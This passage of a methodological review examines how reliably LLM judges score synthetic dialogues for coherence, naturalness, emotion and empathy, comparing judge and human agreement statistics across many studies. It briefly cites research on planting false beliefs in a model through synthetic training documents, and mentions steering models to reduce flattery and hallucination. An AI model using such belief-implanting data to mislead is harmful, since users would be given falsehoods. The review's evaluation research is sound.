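Agreement between human raters on the same texts is a better benchmark, and researchers also use it for empathy ratings. In *EUDAIMONIA*, pairs of people had a kappa of 0.76, so the judge, at 0.71, agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applied this benchmark to 54 judges. Of these, 36 had a correlation with human scores of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also had kappas close enough to the human average of 0.801 to reach the top tier.

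A judge's agreement with human raters has to be compared with human agreement measured the same way. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the judge's rank correlation with the average of 16 experts was 0.715, while the correlation between pairs of experts averaged only 0.158. This comparison favors the judge, because an average of 16 people's ratings is much less noisy than one person's. If pairs correlate at 0.158, one expert should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge's correlation is still higher than that, but by much less than the published comparison suggests.

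The choice of human reference can change the result even more. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority 51%. A judge is more likely to match at least one expert as more experts are added, so this is a poor standard for a filter.

A judge's disagreement with human raters can partly result from the humans disagreeing with each other, as with the legal analyses described earlier. That is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), where the nine human raters had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), the two judges in that study gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with the human ones, so checking that a judge's scores are repeatable can't replace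 comparing them with human ratings.

### Single texts and averages

A judge that scores individual texts poorly can still score whole datasets well. Suppose its score for a dialogue is typically off by one point, in either direction at random. It will often put two dialogues in the wrong order. Over 400 dialogues, though, the errors mostly cancel, and the average is typically off by only 0.05. Two datasets that differ by 0.3 points would nearly always come out in the right order, although averaging would not remove any consistent bias in the scores.

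Contreras measured how well human and LLM scores agreed, both on single answers and on each model's average. People and a panel of three LLM judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same 300 answers on five traits. On single answers, the correlation between human and panel scores ranged from 0.14 for deference (roughly, how far a model sticks to instructions and withholds its own judgement) to 0.60 for guardedness, or caution. The corresponding intraclass correlations (ICCs) were 0.12 and 0.51. When Contreras averaged the scores for each model, the correlation rose for every trait, to 0.38 for deference and 0.78 for guardedness, though these figures are imprecise because there were only 25 models.

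Noise in the human ratings explains some of the judges' weak agreement with people on single answers. Even after averaging the two or more ratings per answer, the human intraclass correlation (ICC) was only 0.43 for guardedness and 0.20 for deference. With ratings this noisy, even a perfect judge could expect a correlation no higher than roughly the square root of the ICC, or 0.66 for guardedness and 0.45 for deference. The judges came close to this limit for guardedness but fell far short of it for deference, so at least part of the weak agreement on deference is due to the judges.

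The choice of sample probably raised the judges' correlation with human raters. Contreras reports deliberately widening the spread of judge scores by drawing answers from the whole range. Correlations are higher when answers differ more in quality, because it is easier to tell a terrible answer from an excellent one than a decent answer from a good one. If the judge scores in an ordinary dataset were spread half as widely, a correlation of 0.60 would drop to about 0.35.

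Sampling this way is still useful, but the developer has to weight the results by each group's share of the full dataset. For example, a judge might pass 9,000 of 10,000 dialogues and fail the other 1,000. People check 100 from each group and reject 20 of the passed ones and 70 of the failed ones. In the sample, the judge caught 70 of the 90 bad dialogues, or 78%. In the full dataset, about 1,800 of the passed dialogues and 700 of the failed ones are bad, so the judge catches only about 28% of the bad dialogues.

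A developer who filters texts by a model's ratings should check how well those ratings agree with human ratings on single texts, and ideally what share of bad texts the filter catches at the chosen cut-off. Comparing two generators or two versions of a dataset depends on average ratings. A paper that validates its judge only by ranking models has shown only that the judge can make such comparisons, which is much easier than rating single texts accurately.

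### Ceiling effects

A judge that gives almost everything the top score is of little use as a filter, even if it is accurate. *ConVAWG* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) generated synthetic chat messages in which abuse builds up over months, for research on violence against women and girls. Four judges scored these dialogues and those of eight other systems from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including coherence and humanlikeness, which is close to naturalness. Of the 171,155 ratings, 57.5% were exactly 5 and 89.3% were 4 or above. For ConVAWG's own dialogues, the figures were 75.1% and 98.3%.

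This crowding at the top is a ceiling effect. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge it but say their conclusions don't depend on absolute scores. Every system wrote dialogues for the same 50 fictional victims. For each victim, the researchers averaged each system's scores and compared them with ConVAWG's using a rank-based test. ConVAWG scored significantly higher overall than all eight systems. It also received the top score more often, with 5s making up 50.7% of its humanlikeness ratings, against 41.4% for GPT-5.2 prompted directly and 27.1% for DeepSeek-V4.

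Pooled ratings work well for comparing systems, because each comparison combines dozens of dialogues and four judges, so small differences in the share of 5s add up to a clear result. A filter can use only the scores of the one dialogue it is applied to. A cut-off of 4 would reject less than 2% of the ratings that ConVAWG's dialogues received. A cut-off of 5 would reject about a quarter, but the rest would be tied, so a developer who wanted the best tenth would have to pick among them at random.

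The result of a strict cut-off would also depend heavily on the judge. ConVAWG's average for humanlikeness was 4.98 with Gemini as judge and 4.02 with GPT-5.2, so requiring a 5 would keep nearly everything with Gemini and probably very little with GPT-5.2. For scenario realism, which measures how faithfully the dialogues follow the planned story, GPT-5.2 gave all 50 scenarios a 4, so raising the cut-off from 4 to 5 would remove them all.

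The high scores may be mostly deserved, since human annotators gave ConVAWG's dialogues an average of 4.59 for humanlikeness. The LLM judges also gave low scores, averaging 1.83, to dialogues that the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B generated with the same pipeline. The judges can evidently recognise very bad dialogues, but it is harder to establish whether they can tell good ones from mediocre ones.

The paper's agreement statistics are weak evidence that judges and people agreed on which dialogues were better. Lyu and colleagues used Gwet's AC2, a weighted statistic that avoids the kappa paradox by estimating chance agreement differently. It tends to give higher values than kappa when one score dominates. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a kappa of 0.565 for one set of diagnoses and a value of 0.757 on AC1, the unweighted version. The four ConVAWG judges had average AC2 values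 between 0.925 and 0.947 against human ratings, but two raters who gave out scores at random in roughly ConVAWG's proportions (75% fives, 23% fours and 2% threes) would get about 0.95.

Before paying any raters, a developer can check for a ceiling by counting how many texts get the top score. If most do, people can compare pairs of texts that the judge scored 5. If they consistently prefer the same text in each pair, the texts differ in quality in ways the scale doesn't capture. If their choices look random, the texts are probably about equally good, and filtering them further would help little.

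## How well do models rate coherence and naturalness?

Some studies find that LLM judges agree well with people on coherence and naturalness, and others find almost no agreement. Part of the difference arises because researchers use each term for several qualities, some of which are much easier to judge than others.

### What the two words mean

A text can be coherent without being fluent, true or relevant. Suppose a customer asks why a parcel is late, and the reason is that a storm closed the road. "Parcel late because storm close road, so driver wait until morning" is coherent but not fluent. "The parcel is late because a strike closed the depot, so the driver waited until morning" is coherent and fluent but false. A clear explanation of how to return shoes is coherent but doesn't answer the question. "The parcel is late. Storms are common in spring. Our drivers use vans" is fluent and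 possibly true, but the sentences don't connect, so it isn't coherent.

Naturalness, too, is separate from correctness. A shop assistant who types "hmm, I think that's the blue one?" sounds natural but may be wrong, while an accurate reply written as numbered legal clauses would sound odd in a chat.

Rubrics often combine some of these qualities. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) tests AI agents that fix software while talking to a simulated user, and it splits coherence into two parts. Local coherence means that each of the agent's turns follows from the conversation so far and isn't redundant. Global coherence means that the turns together lead towards solving the user's problem, which includes asking for missing details and ending the conversation properly. A dialogue scores 3 if it has both, 2 if it has one and 1 if it has neither. A 2 can therefore mean a smooth conversation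 that doesn't lead towards a solution or a repetitive one that does. Developers who filter dialogues would do better to record the two parts separately.

In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) generate conversations between doctors and patients and score them with a rubric that defines coherence as the absence of contradictions. A dialogue earns 10 out of 10 if its symptoms, dates and medical logic are consistent, so one that jumps from chest pain to family history and back could still get full marks.

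Definitions of naturalness differ too. King and Flanigan's rubric gives the top score of 3 to an agent that communicates clearly and concisely, so an assistant that is obviously a machine could still get a 3. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether the whole dialogue reads like a realistic conversation between a person and a chatbot. That question is usually more useful for synthetic data, because the student model learns from the user's turns as well as the assistant's, or at least learns to respond to them.

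### Removing factual accuracy from a coherence score

Alignment researchers often score coherence to exclude garbled answers. Some try to reduce a trait, such as flattery, by steering, which means changing a model's internal activations while it writes. If they steer too hard, the model writes gibberish, which contains no flattery, so the flattery score falls and the experiment looks like a success.

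Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, show how large this effect can be. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B moderately, its answers averaged 80 to 84 out of 100 for coherence, depending on the trait. With a stronger setting, the averages fell to between 11 and 31. To account for this, one of their measures multiplies the fall in the trait by the coherence of the steered answers:

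adjusted effect = (trait score before − trait score after) × coherence / 100

If a trait's score falls from 70 to 20, the adjusted effect is 45 when coherence is 90 and 5 when coherence is 10. Studies of emergent misalignment more often use a coherence cut-off, as Saxena does.

Either method can go wrong if the coherence score also measures the trait. Razdan and Balamurugan found this problem in their own prompt, which they had taken from earlier research on personality traits in language models. The prompt tells the judge to ignore whether an answer is correct, but also to reserve a score of 100 for answers with "no hallucinations". Hallucination, the invention of facts, was one of the traits they were trying to reduce. An answer could therefore lose coherence points for invented facts, so steering that reduced hallucination could appear to improve coherence too.

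In October 2026 they published results with a new prompt, which defines coherence as intelligible, grammatical language with connected ideas and a consistent train of thought. The judge should ignore truth, helpfulness, politeness and morality, and shouldn't reward length. Contradictions within the answer, disconnected sentences and incoherent repetition can still lower the score. This definition separates coherence from factual accuracy but not from fluency, because it includes grammar.

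Razdan and Balamurugan used the new prompt to rescore 960 saved answers, and 872 of them (91%) got exactly 100. In seven of the 12 combinations of model and trait, all 80 answers scored 100. The paper's conclusion about coherence stayed the same. Under both prompts, the two versions of the steering method it compared differed in coherence by an average of about two points or less in every combination.

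It isn't clear how much the new wording changed the scores, because the judge changed as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the old scores and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the new ones, and no human raters checked either set. Running each prompt with both judges would have separated the two effects and required 1,920 more short calls.

For excluding garbled answers, this ceiling effect doesn't matter much, but it makes the scores useless for picking out the most coherent answers.

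The scores below 100 are also somewhat noisy. The two versions of the steering method produced identical answers in 195 cases, and the judge gave different scores to two of these pairs, 10 and 20 points apart, even though it ran at temperature 0. In an earlier comparison on 240 answers, Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 for coherence, compared with 0.89 for the traits. Part of that gap is probably due to the small spread of coherence scores, which lowers correlations.

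### Agreement with people

G-Eval (Liu et al., 2023) agreed with human ratings clearly better than word-overlap measures did. With GPT-4 as the judge, its rank correlation with human ratings of news summaries in the SummEval dataset was 0.582 for coherence, 0.547 for relevance and 0.507 for factual consistency. The ROUGE measures stayed below 0.2 for coherence. On Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about everyday subjects, G-Eval reached 0.605 for coherence and 0.565 for naturalness. A judge with a correlation of about 0.6 still puts many pairs of texts in the wrong order.

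King and Flanigan ran a more recent test on dialogues. They combined four models with three agent designs to make 12 systems, and had people rate 30 dialogues from each, 360 in total. The judge was Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. Its weighted kappa with the human ratings was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. Because kappa and rank correlation measure different things, these figures don't show whether judges have improved since G-Eval.

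The judge did better at ranking whole systems. Of the 66 possible pairs of the twelve systems, King and Flanigan kept only those in which the human ratings clearly differed. The judge correctly ranked all 42 such pairs for naturalness and 43 of 51 (84.3%) for coherence.

| | Naturalness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on single dialogues | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Pairs of systems with a clear human preference | 42 of 66 | 51 of 66 |
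| Pairs the judge ranked correctly | 42 (100%) | 43 (84.3%) |

The other 24 and 15 pairs would have been harder, since even people saw no clear difference. In one important error on coherence, the judge placed GPT-5-mini with the paper's own agent design level with or below other systems, although people rated it the most coherent. A developer who relied on the judge to choose a generator could have passed over the one people rated highest.

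The judge did better on naturalness than on coherence, although naturalness sounds more subjective. Many of the unnatural dialogues had faults that almost any rater would notice. GPT-5 sometimes repeated parts of its hidden instructions to the user or failed to end the conversation properly. Devstral 2 Small, a Mistral model, never answered the user in 23% to 34% of its dialogues. To rate coherence, the judge has to work out which details the agent needed from the user and whether it asked for them.

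Synthetic dialogues from a good generator will contain fewer faults this obvious, so a kappa of 0.70 is probably optimistic for a naturalness filter. King and Flanigan also don't report how well their human raters agreed with each other, so it isn't clear how good the judge's 0.51 for coherence is.

In Zhong and colleagues' study, the human raters barely agreed. The researchers generated 2,000 dialogues in which a user asks a chatbot for advice, half about careers and half about investments. GPT-4.1 rated all of them for naturalness from 1 to 5, and people rated a random 50 on each topic, with four raters per dialogue. The last column of the table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters. An alpha of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

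| Topic | GPT-4.1's average | Human average | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careers | 4.05 | 4.50 | 0.01 |
| Investments | 3.91 | 3.47 | 0.22 |

People rated the career dialogues a full point more natural than those on the other topic, while GPT-4.1 scored the two topics almost the same. It was about half a point stricter than people on the career dialogues and half a point more lenient on the others. But the human averages aren't a firm standard either. People agreed on the career dialogues no better than chance, and with only four raters for each batch of 25 dialogues, one or two unusually generous people could have moved an average noticeably. Zhong and colleagues accept that their human ratings can't reliably separate better dialogues from worse ones.

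A dialogue printed in the paper suggests why the raters disagreed. A user asks for career advice and mentions being 57, doing clerical work in Serbia and having "only post-secondary non-tertiary schooling", a survey term that few people would use in a chat. The user mentions these details because the researchers needed every dialogue to reveal the person's background. One rater might mark the dialogue down for this, while another might see an ordinary request for advice. The rubric's short definition of naturalness doesn't settle which rating is right. If the rubric named such faults, for example "the user recites personal details nobody asked for", people would probably agree more and the judge would have something definite to look for.

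### Real dialogues as a standard

Comparing synthetic dialogues with real ones can show whether a judge detects what synthetic text lacks. Li and colleagues had 256 recorded conversations from a hospital's heart clinic, of staff taking patients' histories before the consultation. Their system, CoRPS-Dial, used these to generate 9,714 synthetic conversations, with the model Qwen3-32B playing both doctor and patient.

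Three medical experts and the model DeepSeek-V2 rated 50 real and 50 synthetic dialogues from 1 to 10 on four criteria, including coherence. The experts' averages for the four criteria ranged from 9.67 to 10 for the real dialogues and from 7.51 to 8.49 for the synthetic ones, a gap of up to two points. DeepSeek-V2's averages ranged from 8.78 to 9.18 for the real dialogues and from 8.40 to 9.06 for the synthetic ones. Li and colleagues conclude that LLM judges miss subtle faults that people notice.

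But other results in the same paper don't fit this conclusion. Human raters scored dialogues from CoRPS-Dial much higher than dialogues from simplified versions of it on the same four criteria.

| Dialogues | Human averages | DeepSeek-V2's averages |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 9.67–10 | 8.78–9.18 |
| CoRPS-Dial, rated alongside real dialogues | 7.51–8.49 | 8.40–9.06 |
| CoRPS-Dial, compared with simplified versions | 9.17–9.56 | 9.02–9.44 |

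The two ranges of human scores for CoRPS-Dial don't overlap. If the higher range is right, the human and judge scores were within 0.15 points of each other on every criterion, and the synthetic dialogues scored less than a point below the real ones. The judge would then have missed much less than the paper concludes.

Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. People may have scored the dialogues relative to whatever else they were rating, so that the same dialogues looked weak next to real ones and excellent next to those from the simplified systems, the worst of which averaged about 6 for coherence. But that wouldn't explain why the judge's scores also rose, if the judge rated each dialogue by itself. Different samples of dialogues could explain part of the change. The paper also reports strong agreement between the experts and the judge on single dialogues, which is hard to reconcile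 with a two-point gap. CoRPS-Dial is therefore weak evidence that judges overlook the faults of synthetic text.

It is even weaker evidence about naturalness, because none of the four criteria covers how natural a dialogue sounds. The others are whether speakers keep to their roles, whether the doctor covers the required questions in order, and whether the text is free of errors and unsafe advice. The researchers also removed "um", greetings and small talk from the real dialogues before using them, and these are some of the clearest signs of natural speech.

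The system's own filter used a separate judge, GLM-4-9B, to score each synthetic dialogue. A model then rewrote parts of those that scored below 7.2, GLM-4-9B's average score for real dialogues. This cut-off was sensible because it corrects for how strict a judge is overall. That was useful here, since the same real dialogues averaged about 9 with DeepSeek-V2 and nearly 10 with the experts. But it works only if the judge's scores reflect what separates real dialogues from synthetic ones. Otherwise, synthetic dialogues can match the real average and still have important faults.

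Li and colleagues also calculated coherence without a judge, as the average similarity in meaning between each turn and the next. By this measure, the synthetic dialogues (0.59) were more coherent than the real ones (0.54). One of the simplified versions also scored higher than the full system (0.56 against 0.51), although people rated the full system as more coherent (9.17 against 7.70). Neighbouring turns can be similar because they connect well or because the speakers repeat themselves, and the calculation doesn't distinguish between the two, so it shouldn't replace a judge.

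Some unnatural features are visible only across many dialogues. The real conversations averaged 34 turns with a standard deviation of 12, while the synthetic ones averaged 42 with a standard deviation of only 4 or 5. A single conversation of 42 turns is natural, so a judge that reads one dialogue at a time cannot notice that thousands of dialogues have almost the same length. A developer can find this in minutes by counting turns.

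### Can judges tell synthetic text from real text?

A judge can also rate how synthetic a text looks. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied whether training on synthetic documents can make a model believe false facts. Models rated the training documents as synthetic, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as more synthetic after revision. Perhaps each revision by a language model adds more of the style these models share. If so, a developer who sends unnatural texts back for revision should check that the revised versions are better.

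A rating like this is hard to interpret by itself, because a judge that called every document synthetic would appear to recognise all the synthetic ones. A blind paired test avoids this problem by showing the judge one real and one synthetic text, both unlabelled, and asking which is which.

*TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) used such a test on synthetic customer-service conversations for a benchmark of tool use. The prompt tells the judge that a human wrote one of the two conversations and a model wrote the other. The judge has to pick the model's, or answer that it can't tell, and state its confidence. It should consider only the language, such as word choice, tone and rhythm, and ignore the topic, the length and the number of requests. It is also told not to reward messy writing for its own sake. The researchers hid the names of the software tools in both conversations so the judge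 couldn't use them as clues.

Unlike a score of 1 to 5, this test has a correct answer, so researchers can check the judge without collecting human ratings. The judge doesn't have to apply a scale consistently, and it can pick between two conversations that would both have scored 5. If real and synthetic texts are indistinguishable, the judge should choose each about equally often. But the test requires real texts from the same setting, and its result describes a whole dataset, so developers can't use it to decide whether to keep a particular dialogue.

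The judge took the synthetic conversation for the human one in 57.0% of 1,299 retail pairs and 68.9% of 718 telecom pairs. Using the same criteria, three colleagues of the researchers made the same mistake in 40 of the 59 pairs on which they reached a decision. Kher and colleagues present this as evidence that their conversations sound human.

The judge picked the synthetic conversation in 740 of the 1,299 retail pairs. If the texts had been indistinguishable, it would have done so in about 650, give or take 36. The judge could apparently distinguish the two kinds of conversation to some extent, but it labelled them the wrong way round more often than correctly.

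The likely reason is that the "real" conversations weren't fully human either. They came from an existing benchmark of AI agents, and the paper's records attribute the retail ones to models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. The prompt said that a human wrote one of the conversations, which was therefore false for at least the assistant's side. The judge was in effect comparing two sets of model-written text, and it chose the one that sounded less like a chatbot.

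One pair of conversations in the paper shows the difference. In the benchmark's conversation, the user opens with a quiz about a famous poem and then makes a long request in several parts. In the synthetic one, the user answers a question with "Yeah, sure, it's Nico Ferri". Both the judge and the reviewers took the synthetic conversation for the human one. This suggests that models judge whether a customer's messages sound human much as people do, which is encouraging for naturalness ratings. But it doesn't show that the synthetic conversations would pass for human when compared with real customers' messages.

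A developer who wants to know that would have to use recorded conversations between people as the reference. Mixing in some pairs in which both conversations are human would also help. If the judge confidently names one conversation in such a pair as synthetic, its confidence on the other pairs doesn't mean much.

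## How well do models rate empathy and emotion?

Affect ratings cover three qualities: the emotion a message expresses, the empathy a reply communicates, and whether the user feels understood. For example, the message "My dog died on Sunday and I keep listening for him" expresses grief. The reply "The house must feel so quiet. What was he like?" communicates empathy, but the user may not feel understood after reading it.

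An LLM judge can rate the emotion and empathy expressed in a text from the words alone, but it can only estimate how a recipient would feel. Synthetic data usually has no recipient to ask, because a model wrote the user's messages too.

### Ratings of emotion

Psychologists often describe an emotion by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and its arousal (how calm or agitated). Grief and rage are both unpleasant, but rage has much higher arousal.

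Models rate the emotional content of single words and pictures much as people do. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) gave models items that large groups of people had rated in earlier studies. They ran each model 20 times and compared its average rating of each item with the human average. For words, GPT-4o's averages correlated with the human averages at 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. For single emotions such as fear and disgust, the correlations were 0.89 to 0.93. Agreement was lowest for arousal, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.81 across models and datasets.

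Rating single words is an easy test. "Great, another delay" uses a cheerful word to express annoyance, and a model could rate "great" correctly but miss the annoyance in the sentence. The human ratings of the words also date from 1999 and 2007, so the models may have seen them in training.

For every dataset and scale, a model's ratings varied less across its 20 runs than ratings varied between people. Repeated runs may therefore miss ambiguous texts. If half of readers find a message angry and the other half find it tired, a model may still rate it as angry in all 20 runs.

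There is less evidence on dialogues. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 4,125 short Japanese conversations between patients with chronic illnesses and their supporters, each written to fit one of 28 emotions. Five models then guessed the intended emotion. The models averaged 0.36 to 0.59 on one measure of how close the guess was in meaning, where 1 is an exact match, and 0.83 to 0.88 on another. The researchers call the labels valid mainly on the basis of the second measure. Neither measure gives the share of correct guesses, which a developer filtering by emotion would need.

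### Rubrics for empathy

Empathy is harder to define than valence. *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 43 definitions of empathy. It uses the common distinction between affective empathy, which is sharing another person's feeling, and cognitive empathy, which is understanding it. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, rated both kinds from 1 to 3 in replies where a model played a doctor giving a diagnosis.

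A reply earns a 3 for affective empathy if it "genuinely shares in and validates the speaker's emotional state". A reader can't tell from the text whether the sharing is genuine, so the judge has to guess. The two judges' ratings had a correlation below 0.5, and GPT-4o scored affective empathy about 0.3 points higher than the other judge did. Cognitive empathy scores showed a ceiling effect, averaging between about 2.8 and 3.0 for every group of patients.

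Other rubrics use questions about behaviour that a reader can point to. EPITOME (2020), a framework for rating replies in online mental-health forums, has three questions, each with a three-point scale. One is "Does the response make an attempt to explore the seeker's experiences and feelings?" The other two are whether the reply expresses warmth or concern and whether it communicates understanding.

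Lend an Ear, a newer framework with five-point scales, has six questions. Three are about good listening, including "To what extent did the supporter validate their partner's emotions?" The other three are about common mistakes: giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself, and dismissing the other person's feelings. If someone's dog has died, the reply "I'm so sorry, that's awful. You should get a puppy" is warm, but it gives unsolicited advice and shows no interest in the dog. Six separate scores would show these problems, which a single empathy score would hide.

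### Models, experts and crowdworkers

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of LLM judges with people. It uses 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support, 50 for each of four frameworks. Two of the frameworks are EPITOME and Lend an Ear. The third, Empathetic Dialogues, has one question on empathy and two on relevance and fluency. The fourth, Perceived Empathy, has nine questions, including how understood or cared for a reply would make the person feel. Together the frameworks have 21 components.

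Three of the paper's authors, all communication specialists, rated every conversation on every component of the paper's framework, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, had also rated the conversations. The models' prompt explained empathic communication and included three examples with expert scores. Gemini is the only model in the main analysis because the three models agreed fairly well with one another.

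The table shows weighted kappa for some of the components. The first column is the median kappa across the three pairs of experts, and the other two compare Gemini's and the crowdworkers' ratings with the median expert rating.

| Component | Among experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
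| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Empathy, one question (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The 2025 preprint gives the last figure as 0.33 in its results but 0.20 in its discussion. The median of the 21 values it prints is 0.33, so 0.20 is probably a mistake.

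*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in February 2026. Northwestern University's press release, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), describes the models as almost as good as experts and much better than other people. This fairly describes the medians. But Gemini's 0.60 doesn't mean it is better than an expert, because the median rating of three experts is easier to match than one expert's rating.

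The medians also don't show how much agreement varied between components. Gemini agreed very well with the experts on whether a supporter encouraged the other person to say more, which is easy to spot. A program that counted question marks might do fairly well at it. Gemini did little better than chance at judging whether the supporter dismissed the other person's feelings.

One supporter in the study wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowdworker agreed, but others took it as validation, understanding or encouragement to say more. The sentence contains no rude or cold words, so a rater has to judge how it would affect the person receiving it.

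Dismissive replies may also have been rare in the sample, which would lower kappa. But the experts rated the same 50 conversations and reached a kappa of 0.49, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Low agreement on dismissive replies is a serious weakness in a filter, because a developer who wants supportive training data probably cares more about removing those replies than about counting questions.

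Gemini tended to agree more with the experts on components where the experts agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 components. A developer can therefore have two or three specialists rate a small sample first, and be suspicious of the judge's scores on any component where they disagree. This check can miss some failures, as on the single empathy question, where the experts agreed moderately well with each other but Gemini did not agree well with them.

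People wrote all the supportive replies in the study. Synthetic replies are usually fluent, polite and warm, so they are likely to have fewer of the obvious failures that make it easier for a judge to agree with experts.

### Why F1 scores misled

Many studies treat the human label as the truth and score the judge against it, often with F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's positive labels that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the judge finds). Kumar and colleagues calculated F1 for the same ratings and found that it could give nearly any impression of their quality.

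F1 depends on the number of levels in the scale, because exact matches are harder on a longer scale and F1 counts a 5 against a 6 as a complete miss. The experts' average F1 was 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME, which has three levels, and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy, which has seven. But their average kappa was lower on EPITOME (0.46) than on Perceived Empathy (0.60).

Researchers can avoid this by splitting the scale into "low" and "high", but the result depends on where they split it. When the team compared one expert with the crowdworkers on how accepted a reply would make someone feel, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the split. With the most favourable split, F1 reached 100 for every component of Perceived Empathy, although most of the kappas were between 0.4 and 0.6. Almost every reply probably fell on the same side of that split.

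F1 can also hide complete failure on rare cases. Suppose 5 of 100 replies are dismissive and a judge passes all 100. For the label "acceptable", its precision is 95% and its recall 100%, so its F1 is about 97. For the label "dismissive", its F1 is 0. F1 is still a reasonable measure for a filter if the developer calculates it for the texts the filter should reject, at the cut-off the filter will use.

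### Whose rating counts?

The comparisons so far use expert ratings as the standard, but the Perceived Empathy data also contains ratings from the people who had described their problems. These support-seekers agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts. On the six components that could be compared, their median kappa was 0.33 with crowdworkers and 0.11 with experts.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that support-seekers and crowdworkers may both give high scores because they want to be nice about a stranger's effort. Their ratings would then look similar even without agreement about which replies are good.

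A kappa of 0.33 means the crowdworkers and support-seekers agree to some extent on which replies are better. Generous scoring alone can't explain it, because two groups that both gave high scores at random would have a kappa of about 0.

It could, however, explain why the experts scored so low, because weighted kappa falls when one group is stricter than the other. If both groups' ratings are equally spread out, then

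weighted kappa = r × 2s² / (2s² + d²)

where r is the correlation between the two groups' ratings, s is the standard deviation and d is the difference between their averages. Suppose the experts' ratings had the same correlation with the support-seekers' as the crowdworkers' did, 0.33, and the experts were merely stricter. To bring kappa down to 0.11, d would have to be 2s:

0.33 × 2s² / (2s² + 4s²) = 0.11

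If the experts differed from the support-seekers only in strictness, they would have to score three points lower on average, given a standard deviation of 1.5 on the seven-point scale. A gap that large is possible, but the two groups probably also disagreed about which replies were better. A rank correlation would measure that disagreement, because it ignores strictness.

Experts and recipients may disagree partly because experts rate a message's wording, while recipients rate the effort behind it. A clumsy message can be comforting if the sender clearly tried. Still, lay people don't reject the experts' criteria. In Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, participants reliably identified replies that met such criteria as expressing more empathy, even though people often failed to express the empathy they felt. However,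 people can recognise empathy in a reply without feeling better after reading it.

Neither group predicted the recipients' ratings well, since 0.33 is also low. A developer who wants users to feel understood would need ratings from people who received replies to their own problems. Trained raters are the better standard for checking a rule such as "don't dismiss the user's feelings".

### Comfort and agreement

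Recipients' ratings also have a weakness, because people can like a reply that doesn't help them. Suppose a user writes that a roommate ate their leftovers to humiliate them. "That sounds infuriating" comforts the user. "Could she have thought they were hers?" suggests another explanation. "She's clearly trying to humiliate you" is also supportive in tone, but it confirms an interpretation that may be wrong.

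*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measured three broad behaviours separately and called them Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each of 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or looked for advice three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, checked each reply for nine specific behaviours, three for each broad one, and rated the strength of those they found from 1 to 4.

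To check the judges, two raters with clinical training scored 60 of the replies. The table again shows weighted kappa.

| Raters compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Expert average and Qwen3.8-Max | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Expert average and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| The two judges | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expert average and lay average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

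These are good results for current judges, which agreed with the experts at 0.63 to 0.72. The results are least certain for Endorse, where the experts agreed with each other at only 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). The researchers also picked the replies to cover the whole range of Qwen's own Endorse scores. That was sensible because endorsement is fairly rare, but it makes high agreement easier to reach than on an ordinary batch.

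The lay raters often missed endorsement even though the questions asked about it directly. Both experts marked endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of lay raters recognized it in 18 of them. The lay raters also found the replies about equally helpful, rating the friend's 2.87 out of 4 and the therapist's 2.78, although the friend's replies endorsed the user's view more and reframed it less.

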